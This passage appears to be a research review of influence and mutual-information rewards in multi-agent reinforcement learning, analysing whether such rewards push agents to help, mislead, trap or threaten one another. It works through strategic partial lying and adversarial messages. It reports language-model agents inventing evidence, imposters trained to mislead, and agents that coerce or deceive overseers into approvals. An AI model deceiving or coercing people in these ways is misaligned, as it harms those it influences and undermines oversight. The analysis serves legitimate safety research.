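Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, the agents settled on a shared heading and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and average empowerment stayed much higher, so selfish control-seeking doesn't always produce domination.

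In a flock of 100, one agent was designated the leader and all the others maximised its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock. The other agents aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

Helping one party gain control can take control from someone who never agreed to it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to maximise a user's empowerment in small grid worlds. A bystander ended up with less empowerment than it had beside an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities.

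## Whether messages the target can ignore must be helpful

A message can't block a path or hold anyone in place, so limiting an influencer to messages seems to keep the influence reward and avoid the harm. Jaques and colleagues conceded that an agent could influence others harmfully through ordinary actions, but argued that influence through messages avoids this problem. They tested message-sending agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

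### The argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Nothing compels the target to act on a message. If the message contains nothing of value, the target can ignore it.
2. Training adjusts the target's choice of actions only to increase the target's own reward from the environment.
3. The target will therefore change its action in response to a message only if the message helps it to get that reward.
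4. The sender earns an influence reward only when the target changes its action.

If all four hold, a sender can earn the reward only by telling the target something useful. This protection comes entirely from how the target behaves. The formula is the same as before, except that it uses the influencer's message from the previous time step instead of its action. Under this formula, a message that leads the target away from an apple can still earn as much as one that leads the target to it.

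### The message experiment

At every step, each of the five agents chose one symbol from a small set (nine in the best Cleanup setting, seven in Harvest), and all the other agents received it at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. The part of each agent's network that chose movements learned only from the environment's reward, while the part that chose symbols learned from the weighted sum αe + βc.

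In Cleanup, the best setting was α = 0 and β = 2.752, so the part of the agent that chose symbols worked best when it got no reward for apples. In Harvest, the best setting was α = 1 and β = 4.825. The comparison agents had the same network but chose their symbols using the environment's reward alone, and those symbols showed almost no connection with what other agents did next. The influence-rewarded agents learned faster, earned more as a group for most of training, and used their symbols more consistently to indicate their own actions.

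In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, agents' symbols were closely connected with other agents' next actions only at steps where influence was at or above its mean, and fewer than 10% of steps had above-average influence. They concluded that targets listen selectively, when listening benefits them. But selecting the steps where targets reacted most to messages would tend to show a connection between messages and reactions whether or not the reactions benefited the targets. Rarely used symbols could also produce the pattern, since rare signals earn the largest influence rewards.

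A comparison of 100 experimental conditions with different settings and random seeds provides more direct evidence. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more individual reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, differences in influence account for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

The argument predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that heeding messages caused the higher reward. A good learning rate could make an agent better at both collecting apples and reading symbols. An agent that moves competently also has more ways to respond to a message than one that is stuck in a corner. A stronger test would replace the messages trained agents receive with random symbols and measure how much reward the agents lose.

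### Why a lone decision-maker can't lose

The argument has support from a classic result in decision theory. Suppose a decision-maker receives a message m, knows how messages relate to the facts, and then chooses an action a with payoff u(a). Its best expected payoff satisfies

Σ_m p(m) · max_a E[u(a) | m] ≥ max_a E[u(a)].

The decision-maker can choose a different action for each message on the left side, but must choose one action for all messages on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because choosing the same action after every message is always an option. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, likewise reason that a decision-maker can always ignore the information. They also state a more general theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1953. With finitely many possibilities, one source of information is at least as good as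 another for every decision problem exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisier version of the first.

The inequality guarantees that the target loses nothing, but it doesn't determine how much the target gains, and the influence reward is a poor measure of that gain. Suppose two apples are worth 1.00 and 1.01, and a message tells the target which is which. The target follows it every time, so the sender's reward averages 1 bit, but the target gains only 0.005. Suppose instead that a path is worth 1 to the target, except that one time in a hundred a hazard makes it worth −50. A reliable warning raises the target's expected payoff by 0.5, a hundred times as much as the apple message does, but the sender's reward averages only 0.081 bits.

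### How much lying pays

A sender that lies only some of the time can keep its influence, and may even increase it. Jaques and colleagues reasoned that when agents meet repeatedly, a sender has nothing to gain from lying, because the target would learn to stop listening. That is true if lying makes the sender's messages worthless, which occasional lies need not do.

Suppose there is an apple behind a wall 30% of the time, and only the sender can see it. Going there earns the target 1 if there is an apple and −1 if there isn't, and staying put earns 0. With no message, the target would average −0.4 by going, so it stays. The sender can signal "go" or "stay". It always signals "go" when there is an apple, and sometimes when there isn't. The target knows how often this happens and responds in whatever way is best for itself. The influence reward is calculated from what the target could predict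 about the sender's signals.

| How often the sender signals "go" when there is no apple | Share of all signals that are "go" | Influence reward (bits per step) | Target's gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0.881 | 0.3 |
| 2 times in 7 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.1 |
| 3 times in 7 | 60% | 0.971 | 0 |
| Half the time | 65% | 0 (the target ignores it) | 0 |

A sender rewarded only for influence does best in the second row, where its lies remove two-thirds of the benefit the target would get from honest signals. The target still follows the signal, because a "go" is right 60% of the time. Training would push an honest sender toward these lies from the start. When "go" makes up 30% of the signals, each one earns 1.737 bits and each "stay" earns 0.515, so a false "go" earns more than three times as much as a true "stay". If the reference distribution were the sender's own policy, the honest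 sender would earn nothing, like any other deterministic influencer.

In the best setting for Cleanup, the part of the network that chose symbols learned only from the influence reward, so nothing in its reward opposed this incentive. This doesn't show that the agents actually sent misleading symbols, and the consistency of their symbols with their own actions suggests that many were informative.

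The third row is the limit of what the target will tolerate. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) call such a limit an obedience constraint, which requires that the target do at least as well on average by following a recommendation as by doing anything else. They argue that the 2019 method lacked these constraints, and they build a version of them into the sender's training. This keeps targets listening, but a sender can only just meet the constraint and leave the target no better off than it would be without messages.

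*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that when interests diverge, senders may share only what benefits themselves, which discourages receivers from paying attention. An influence reward gives the sender a reason to be just truthful enough to keep the receiver's attention.

### When the sender can also act

In the wall example, the worst a well-informed target can do is gain nothing. It can lose if the sender also controls what happens next. Take the earlier chore, which costs the target 2, and a sender that will take 4 from it for refusing. A target that always makes the best choice has these payoffs:

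- no sender: it refuses and gets 0
- a penalty but no warning: it refuses and gets −4
- a penalty and a warning: it complies and gets −2

The warning is useful to a target that faces the penalty, so the target heeds it and the sender has influence. But the target would have been better off without the sender, because it can't ignore the penalty the way it can ignore the message.

Lin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the sender takes no actions in the environment, but the agents in Cleanup and Harvest could move around and fine one another as well as send messages. Their movements and fines earned them no influence reward, which removes one motive for making threats credible. An agent might still learn to fine its rivals if that left it more apples, and its messages could then gain influence by announcing the fines. The measures Jaques and colleagues used to study the symbols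 would not distinguish such a threat from a helpful tip, since both reveal what the sender is about to do.

### When others react to the information

Blackwell's result also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the target is informed. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game, due to Bassan and others, in which this assumption fails. Two players guess the colour of a card, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player guesses the opposite of the first, and each expects $3. If both learn the colour beforehand, both guess correctly and get $2 each.

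Neither player can do better by being the only one to ignore the information, because a player who guesses wrong while the other guesses right gets nothing. A sender that announced the colour would earn 1 bit just for influencing the first player, while making both players poorer. Messages in the 2019 experiment also went to every agent at once. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, a truthful message about a good patch could help each agent reach it but leave the group with fewer apples.

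*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two competing manufacturers. Suppose the price of their product is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower has more information than in the simultaneous game but earns less. It can't credibly promise to ignore what it sees, because once the leader has made 6 units, still making 4 would earn the follower only 8.

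A target can also be hurt by learning something independently, because this can change what a sender will tell it. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) includes a game in which the receiver gives one of the possible states a probability μ. Its expected payoff is 2 − 3μ if μ is below one half, and 2μ otherwise. If μ starts at 0.5, a weak clue that moves it to 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances lowers the receiver's expected payoff from 1 to 0.775.

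Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception. In these games, more information can't hurt a player. Cleanup and Harvest are not zero-sum, because every agent can gain from cooperation.

### Targets that are still learning

The argument also assumes that the target already knows which messages to ignore. At the start of training, the target's network reacts to symbols in arbitrary ways, and the sender is rewarded for those reactions too. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most ways of making actions depend on messages are actively unhelpful, especially before the sender has developed a good code. They still reward listeners for reacting, to get communication started, and rely on the task reward to find a useful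 code later. The second step of the argument fails under this bonus, because the target is rewarded for reacting as well as for collecting apples.

A new sender can harm even a well-trained target. Suppose the target in the wall example has learned from an honest sender that "go" always means an apple. It then meets a sender that signals "go" at random half the time. The new sender earns 1 bit per step, while the target averages −0.2, which is worse than if it had never listened. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their reasoning might not cover one-off encounters like this. The target could learn to ignore the new sender over repeated meetings, but it would lose reward until it did.

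A target can do well with one partner without understanding the partner's code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate and earned the maximum reward, even though on average they interpreted the signals differently about half the time. Pairs that had settled on mismatched interpretations could not adapt to a new partner.

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm ignorable messages can do during learning. Their sender could only add numbers to what a learner saw. The numbers hid nothing from the learner and did not change its rewards or the effects of its actions. Lu and colleagues proved that such messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for each situation, if it starts out treating all messages alike. They also proved that any learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find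 it, though the messages may slow it down.

Neural networks have neither protection, because an update for one situation can change the network's behaviour in others. In simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, hostile messages greatly reduced the networks' reward during training, while messages from a sender designed to help made them learn faster. The hostile messages appeared to work by making what the networks learned early in an episode interfere with what they learned later. In another test, messages sent during training created a weakness that the sender could exploit afterwards, for example to steer a robot arm to a target the sender chose.

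The 2019 agents were also neural networks, but their senders were much less capable. Lu and colleagues' sender learned from complete training runs, more than eight million of them in the pole-balancing task. When Lu and colleagues instead trained a hostile sender alongside the learner, as in the 2019 experiment, the learner eventually ignored it.

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that the effect of manipulative messages depends on whether the target can adapt. A self-interested agent learned to send such messages to a cooperative team with fixed policies, and the team's performance fell. When the other agents could also learn, they neutralised the manipulation. The manipulation emerged when agents competed for limited resources, as they do for apples in Cleanup and Harvest.

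### Rewards with a direction

If the target's freedom to ignore messages isn't enough, the designer can specify which way the influence should go. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did this by choosing the sign of an information reward. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals is worth reaching. Another, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice's objective is

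E[r] + β · I(A; G | S),

where r is her task reward and I(A; G | S) is how much her actions reveal about the goal G to someone who can see her state S. If Bob is a friend, β is positive and Alice gains by revealing the goal. If he is a rival, β is negative and she gains by hiding it.

In a five-by-five grid with goals in the two top corners, the friendly Alice moved left or right on her first move. The rival Alice went straight up for as long as she could without lengthening her route. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it. In another game, the rival Alice learned in about half of the training runs to take a longer route to a master key that opened both doors, so Bob could not tell where she was going until later. The friendly Alice never learned to do this.

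Strouse and colleagues varied how much Alice revealed and measured Bob's performance, so their results are better causal evidence than the 2019 correlations. They trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best, which shows what a capable observer can do with the information. However, the sign of the mutual-information term only determines whether Alice is rewarded for informing Bob, and the designer still has to know whether informing him is good. Mutual information would be just as high if Alice consistently signalled the wrong corner, although her task reward discourages that and Bob could learn to read the reversed code anyway.

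Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that depends on the truth. Their language models played a text version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter who is killing them. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records its probabilities. If B is the sum of the probabilities they give to the true imposter, a crewmate's reward for speaking is

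r = B after the message − B before it.

The reward is positive when a message shifts the listener's belief towards the truth and negative when it shifts it away. A message that only moves suspicion from one innocent player to another earns nothing. If a listener suspects four players equally, at 0.25 each, a message could raise one of them to 0.85 and lower the other three to 0.05 each.

| Player the message incriminates | KL divergence from earlier beliefs | Sarkar and colleagues' reward, per listener |
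|---|---|---|
| The imposter | 1.152 bits | +0.60 |
| An innocent crewmate | 1.152 bits | −0.20 |

Sarkar and colleagues reversed the formula's sign for imposters, which trained them to mislead. The formula can train players to help or to mislead only because the program has access to the imposter's identity.

The full method doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from also training crewmates to predict the imposter from what they saw and heard, and the speaking reward added relatively little. After several rounds of training against improving imposters, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

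The reward depends on whether listeners end up with a true belief, not on whether the message is true. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence that persuaded others to vote for the real imposter, which Sarkar and colleagues consider potentially dangerous outside the game. Imposters also copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused others, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

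Moving crewmates' beliefs towards the truth helps them because they win by voting out the imposter. In the card game, a sender would earn this kind of reward in full for announcing the colour, even though the announcement lowers each player's expected payoff from $3 to $2.

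## What training experiments show

The derivations show which behaviour an influence reward favours, but not what agents will learn to do, because agents also receive a task reward, the environment limits their options, and their targets learn too. A direct test of sign indifference needs an influencer that is able to both help and harm its target, and a record of how the target fares, but few published experiments meet both conditions.

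### A box that could only open

Jaques and colleagues built Box Trapped to check that their reward worked as they expected. Agents trained with the reward used a special action to open the box in 88% of runs, while agents trained without the reward never did. Jaques and colleagues described the effect on the trapped agent as strong and, in this case, prosocial.

The experiment shows that the reward can make an agent stop eating to change what another agent does. But releasing the other agent was the only big change available, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would prefer helping to harming.

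A mirror-image test would start with the target free and give the influencer an action that closes the box. The apples, the reward weights and the training would stay the same. Suppose a free agent makes a certain move towards the apples 90% of the time, while a trapped agent, with nowhere to go, makes the same move half the time. An influencer that rarely uses its special action would earn 0.531 bits for opening the box in the original test and 0.737 bits for closing it in the mirror test. Closing earns more in this example because random behaviour is more surprising against a predictable baseline than predictable behaviour is against a random one.

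Trapping a target usually has a drawback for the influencer, because the target may stop responding. The drawback should be small here, since a free agent with unlimited apples has little reason to respond to its neighbour anyway. Based on the formula and the environment, we should therefore expect many influencers to close the box. If they rarely did, something other than the immediate reward must be preventing it.

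A stricter version would include one trapped agent and one free agent, and let the influencer operate only one of the two doors. This would show which change it chooses when both are available. No one appears to have published either version.

### Higher totals in Cleanup and Harvest

In their main experiments of 2019, Jaques and colleagues placed five agents in each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, a group that picks too quickly runs out of apples. The researchers ran five random seeds for each model, using the best settings they had found. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

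| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, an earlier method in which agents see one another's rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Basic influence more than doubled the A3C total in both games. The version with learned predictions more than quadrupled it in Cleanup but raised it by only 21% in Harvest. These gains are evidence against the idea that influence rewards usually lead to destructive behaviour. In both games, even an exploited agent earns more when others cooperate than when everyone acts selfishly, so at least some targets probably benefited.

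However, the search for good settings favoured cooperative results. Jaques and colleagues varied the number of influencers, the influence weight and other settings, and reported the settings that performed best. If a larger weight had made influencers block their neighbours, total reward would probably have fallen and the search would have rejected that weight. The influence models also led in a plot of the five best settings for each model, but the same search had selected those settings.

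The best basic setting in Cleanup was also unusual in giving the influence reward to both the influencer and the agents it influenced. Those agents therefore had a reason to react even when reacting brought them no apples, which made their reactions weaker evidence that the influence had served their interests.

### What the group total can hide

A high total reward does not show that every agent did well. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents to value the rewards of the whole group. These agents achieved high totals, but in Cleanup every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less. So a high total doesn't rule out the same outcome for agents trained to influence one another.

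To account for inequality, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the total by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. The influence models still scored higher. But the penalty for excluding an agent can be small. If four agents earn equal amounts and the fifth earns nothing, G is 0.2, so the adjusted score is still 80% of the total. Shutting out one agent in this way would therefore improve the adjusted score whenever it raised the total by more than 25%.

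In Harvest, removing an agent can raise the group's total reward because fewer agents are left to exhaust the apples. Jaques and colleagues found runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples and the total was very high. They treated these runs as spurious and excluded them from the main results, as earlier researchers had done. Excluding them meant that a failure to learn was not counted as cooperation. But the excluded runs would be worth examining for coercion, since an agent that others keep away from the apples might also appear to have failed to learn.

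*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a version of Harvest where agents can temporarily remove one another from play with a beam. Earlier work on that game found that agents eventually learn to use the beam strategically. The apples last longer because fewer agents are harvesting, not because the agents have learned restraint.

The 2019 games instead used the fining beam described earlier, and Jaques and colleagues did not report how often agents fired it. If the totals include fines, each hit would have lowered the group's total by 51, so frequent hits seem unlikely in the best runs. But the totals don't show whether agents cooperated peacefully or were always deterred by the threat of a fine.

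### The agent that moved only for apples

Jaques and colleagues looked at individual runs to see how influence had produced cooperation. In one Cleanup run, four agents kept wandering while they waited for apples to appear. The fifth, the only influencer, stood still except when it was going after an apple.

The influencer's movements came to signal whether there were apples. When it set off towards an apple outside another agent's view, the other agent could infer that an apple had appeared and changed what it was likely to do. In another moment of high influence, an agent cleaning the river couldn't see the apple patch, but it could tell that no apples had grown yet because the influencer didn't head there.

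This is good evidence that an influence reward can lead to informative behaviour. Whether the information helped the targets is less clear. An agent that learns of an apple may reach it first, or may walk towards an apple that the influencer eats. An agent that learns there are no apples may usefully continue cleaning, but by this description the influencer did none of the cleaning itself. Each agent's individual reward in this run would help settle this, but Jaques and colleagues did not report those rewards. They also chose their examples from high-scoring models, so these don't show what influencers did in runs that went badly.

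### Fewer attacks in a commons game

In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, Cuervo and Alzate (2020) come closest to measuring aggression directly. They trained ten agents in a game much like Harvest. Each agent had a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 time steps. Agents had an incentive to attack because removing others left more apples for the attacker.

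Each agent's training objective included the estimated mutual information between its action probabilities and its next observation of nearby agents. Training increased this quantity directly instead of adding a reward for each action. A comparison group had the same design, but with the weight on mutual information set to zero. Cuervo and Alzate ran each version 30 times, for 10 million steps per run.

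| Average at the end of training | Without the mutual-information term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 212 | 293 |
| Equality (1 means equal shares) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Share of time agents were in play | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Agents trained with the term attacked one another much less, even though the objective didn't distinguish help from harm. They spent 18% of their time out of the game, compared with 49% for agents trained without it. Assuming hits didn't overlap, that is about 7 hits per agent per 1,000 steps with the term and about 20 without it.

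One possible explanation is that an agent that has left the game can't respond to anything for 25 steps, so an influencer that shoots it loses later mutual information. Cuervo and Alzate instead suggest that the extra term helps agents escape a competitive style of play that ordinary training gets stuck in. They also note that maximising mutual information encourages exploration.

The course of training fits their account fairly well. In both groups, agents first learned to pick apples quickly, then exhausted the supply and began to fight. The groups diverged after about 2.7 million steps. Soon afterwards, estimated mutual information in the group trained with the mutual-information term peaked at about ten times the comparison group's level. It then declined, but these agents remained more peaceful. A third group with a larger entropy bonus and no mutual-information term would have shown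 whether exploration alone could produce the same result.

Cuervo and Alzate also report a cooperation score of 14.5 with the term and 3.0 without it. This overstates the improvement, because they calculate the score by multiplying the agents' average reward by a normalised measure of mutual information. The term trains agents to raise mutual information, which increases the score whether or not it helps anybody. The average reward rose by 39%.

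The experiment is evidence against a simple prediction that rewarding mutual information makes agents more violent. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. Time in play doesn't reflect whether one agent blocks another's path, and a successful threat to shoot would make the game look more peaceful by that measure.

### Three doors and one useful room

Experiments with teams that share a reward have tested a related weakness, which is that mutual information doesn't measure whether an effect is worth having. Wang and colleagues built a maze with a large room on one side and three small rooms on the other. A switch in the large room opens the doors to all three small rooms, and each small room has a switch that opens its own door. Both agents must reach the upper-right room to earn any reward, so one has to hold a door open while the other goes through.

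One agent can affect the other's movement at six combinations of a switch and a door, but only two involve the room that matters. Wang and colleagues rewarded some agents based on mutual information and others based on their Value of Interaction, which takes the other agent's expected return into account.

After 7,400 training updates, the mutual-information reward was still similar for all three doors. The value-based reward was noisy at first because it included the agents' curiosity about new places, and every room was new. As their curiosity faded, the value-based reward highlighted only the two useful combinations, and the agents that received it performed better.

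The result follows from the formula. If stepping on a switch lets a teammate through a door, the teammate's next position depends on the switch just as much when the room behind the door is empty as when it is valuable.

Ignoring value wasn't always a disadvantage. In a simpler maze with one door between two rooms, every interaction at the door was useful. The mutual-information reward highlighted the important places within 100 updates, while the value-based reward took up to 2,100. Wang and colleagues concluded that mutual information works better when all the available interactions help with the task.

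They also tested the reward of Jaques and colleagues in the simpler maze, with a curiosity bonus added. This combination was among the methods that failed to learn the solution. Part of the reason may be that the reward depends on a teammate's choice of action, whereas a closed door mainly affects where the teammate ends up.

### Settling for the wrong rescue

*PMIC* reports a different problem in a game called Wildlife Rescue. Two agents each choose to rescue animal A, B or C, or nothing (N), and receive a shared reward that depends on both choices.

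| First agent / second agent | A | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| N | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is for both agents to rescue A. But a pair that has settled on B gets −30 if only one of them switches to A, so it is hard to leave B by trial and error.

Mutual information between the agents' actions doesn't help them leave. They receive 11 if both always rescue A and 7 if both always rescue B, but the mutual information is zero in both cases. If they use a shared random signal to rescue A together half the time and B together the other half, their average reward is 9 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Adding C as an equally likely third choice raises the mutual information to 1.585 bits and lowers the average reward to 7.67.

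The experiment tested VM3-AC, which maximises the mutual information between the agents' actions, and SIC, which maximises it between each agent's behaviour and a signal shared by the team. Over ten random seeds, both settled on inferior rescues more often than PMIC's own method, which treats good runs and bad runs differently. The correlation measured under both methods was also high for the inferior rescues, sometimes higher than for the best one.

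These comparisons show that separating good runs from bad ones helped, but showing that the mutual-information term made matters worse would require a comparison with otherwise identical agents that lacked it.

The maze and Wildlife Rescue were both fully cooperative, so an agent that harmed its teammate would have lowered its own task reward by the same amount. Neither game let an agent gain anything by force. The experiments therefore show that the influence reward ignores the value of the influence, but they don't show coercion.

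### Steering another agent in 2025

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trained two agents that move around a circle and sense when they cross paths. Each agent could earn one reward for influencing the other and a second for being influenced. Both rewards were based on the mutual information between the patterns of crossings an agent actively caused and those it passively observed.

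In the most relevant experiment, the first agent received a private signal at the start of each episode indicating which half of the circle the second agent should occupy. The first agent gained 1 for every step the second spent in the correct half and lost 1 for every step it spent in the other. The second agent received no reward for its location.

The second agent did not cooperate without the mutual-information rewards, but the first agent learned to steer the second to the correct half when the rewards were added. Fernando and colleagues explain that the first agent could reward the second by interacting with it, and so could guide or manipulate it for the first agent's benefit.

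In the earlier terms, this resembles an offer more than a threat. The second agent lost nothing by going to either half, and it received a reward from the interaction. But the steering agent received all of the task reward, and the method did not check whether the destination was good for the second agent. If one half of the circle had been harmful, the same inducement might have drawn the second agent there, though Fernando and colleagues did not test this.

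Steering also depended on the second agent's reward for being influenced. When Fernando and colleagues removed this reward and left only the one for influencing, the agents spent little time together and the first agent had more difficulty directing the second. They averaged their results over five runs. This suggests that a reward for influence has more effect when the target is also rewarded for being influenced, and that such a target loses some of the protection it would get from responding only when it benefits.

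### Adding the target's reward

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain influence reward with two versions that take the target's results into account. Four agents choose at each step whether to consume an item, explore or do nothing. Consuming earns a reward of 1. Exploring earns nothing immediately, but enough successful exploration increases production for everyone. Two agents must explore at once to be certain of success, so each agent has an incentive to leave the exploring to others.

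Kölle and colleagues compared three groups of agents that influenced one another through messages. The first group received the plain influence reward, the second received the influence multiplied by the target's own reward, and the third received an estimate of how much the message had changed the target's expected return. The researchers trained each group with three random seeds and tested it over 600 episodes.

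All three groups earned more than agents with only a curiosity bonus, which earned more than agents with no bonus. Multiplying influence by the target's reward gave the highest total and the most consistent results. Agents with the plain influence reward explored the most.

In the apple example, multiplying the KL divergence by the target's expected apples gives 0.531 × 0.9 = 0.478 for helping and 0.531 × 0.1 = 0.053 for blocking, so helping is rewarded nine times as much. But this method uses the target's reward, not the change in that reward, so an influencer that reduced a target's reward from 10 to 5 would still receive a positive reward.

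The plain influence reward did well in this social dilemma, which supports the positive findings of 2019. The experiment did not test for harm, though, because the agents could not punish or block one another. The comparisons with the simpler agents also do not separate the effect of the influence reward from that of the message channel that came with it. In the best group, two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed. Kölle and colleagues did not establish whether messages caused this uneven division of work.

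### Results from 2026

Rewarding mutual information has had mixed results even in cooperative tasks. Yu and colleagues compared PMIC, which separates good runs from bad ones, with MAPPO, a standard training method without an influence reward, on StarCraft combat maps. PMIC won less often on several maps, with win rates of 89.3% against 94.1%, 83.7% against 90.5% and 65.8% against 71.2%. It won more often on the corridor map, 61.2% against 54.8%. Separating good runs from bad ones therefore doesn't guarantee that an influence reward will help.

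Designers continue to add information about value to influence rewards. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, estimates how one vehicle's action affects another's next action. It combines this estimate with a comparison between the team value of the second vehicle's action and the average value of the actions it might have taken, so influence alone no longer determines the reward.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach to cooperation among agents that can't see one another's rewards. Its agents estimate how well the others are doing and include those estimates in their own objectives. This was enough to start and maintain cooperation in three games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest. An agent may therefore be able to take others' welfare into account without seeing their rewards, if its estimates are good enough.

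The same experiments give another reason to look beyond group totals. In Harvest, agents that could see the others' true rewards produced more than those that estimated them, but the extra production went to only a few of the agents.

### No direct measurement of coercion

No published study appears to have directly measured coercion produced by an influence reward. Cuervo and Alzate measured the effects of attacks but not of threats. The video game adversary described earlier did not learn its behaviour through training.

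*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion, deception and coercion among agents built on language models. In tasks where one agent oversaw another, every model tested could turn some rejections into approvals by at least one of these means. The study shows that such behaviour can be measured, but it tested existing models and did not examine the effect of training them with an influence reward.

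Yang and colleagues offer a more useful experimental design. They compared how much control a bystander had beside a trained assistant and beside a reference assistant. On the same layouts, how often the bystander lost control changed with the trained assistant's objective, so the environment alone could not explain the harm.

A similar experiment could train the same influencer with and without the influence reward and compare how much the target earns in each case. The experimenter could also make the target refuse on some steps and record how the influencer responds, to detect threats that normally succeed without punishment. Cleanup and Harvest already have a fining beam that the influencer could use to punish refusal.
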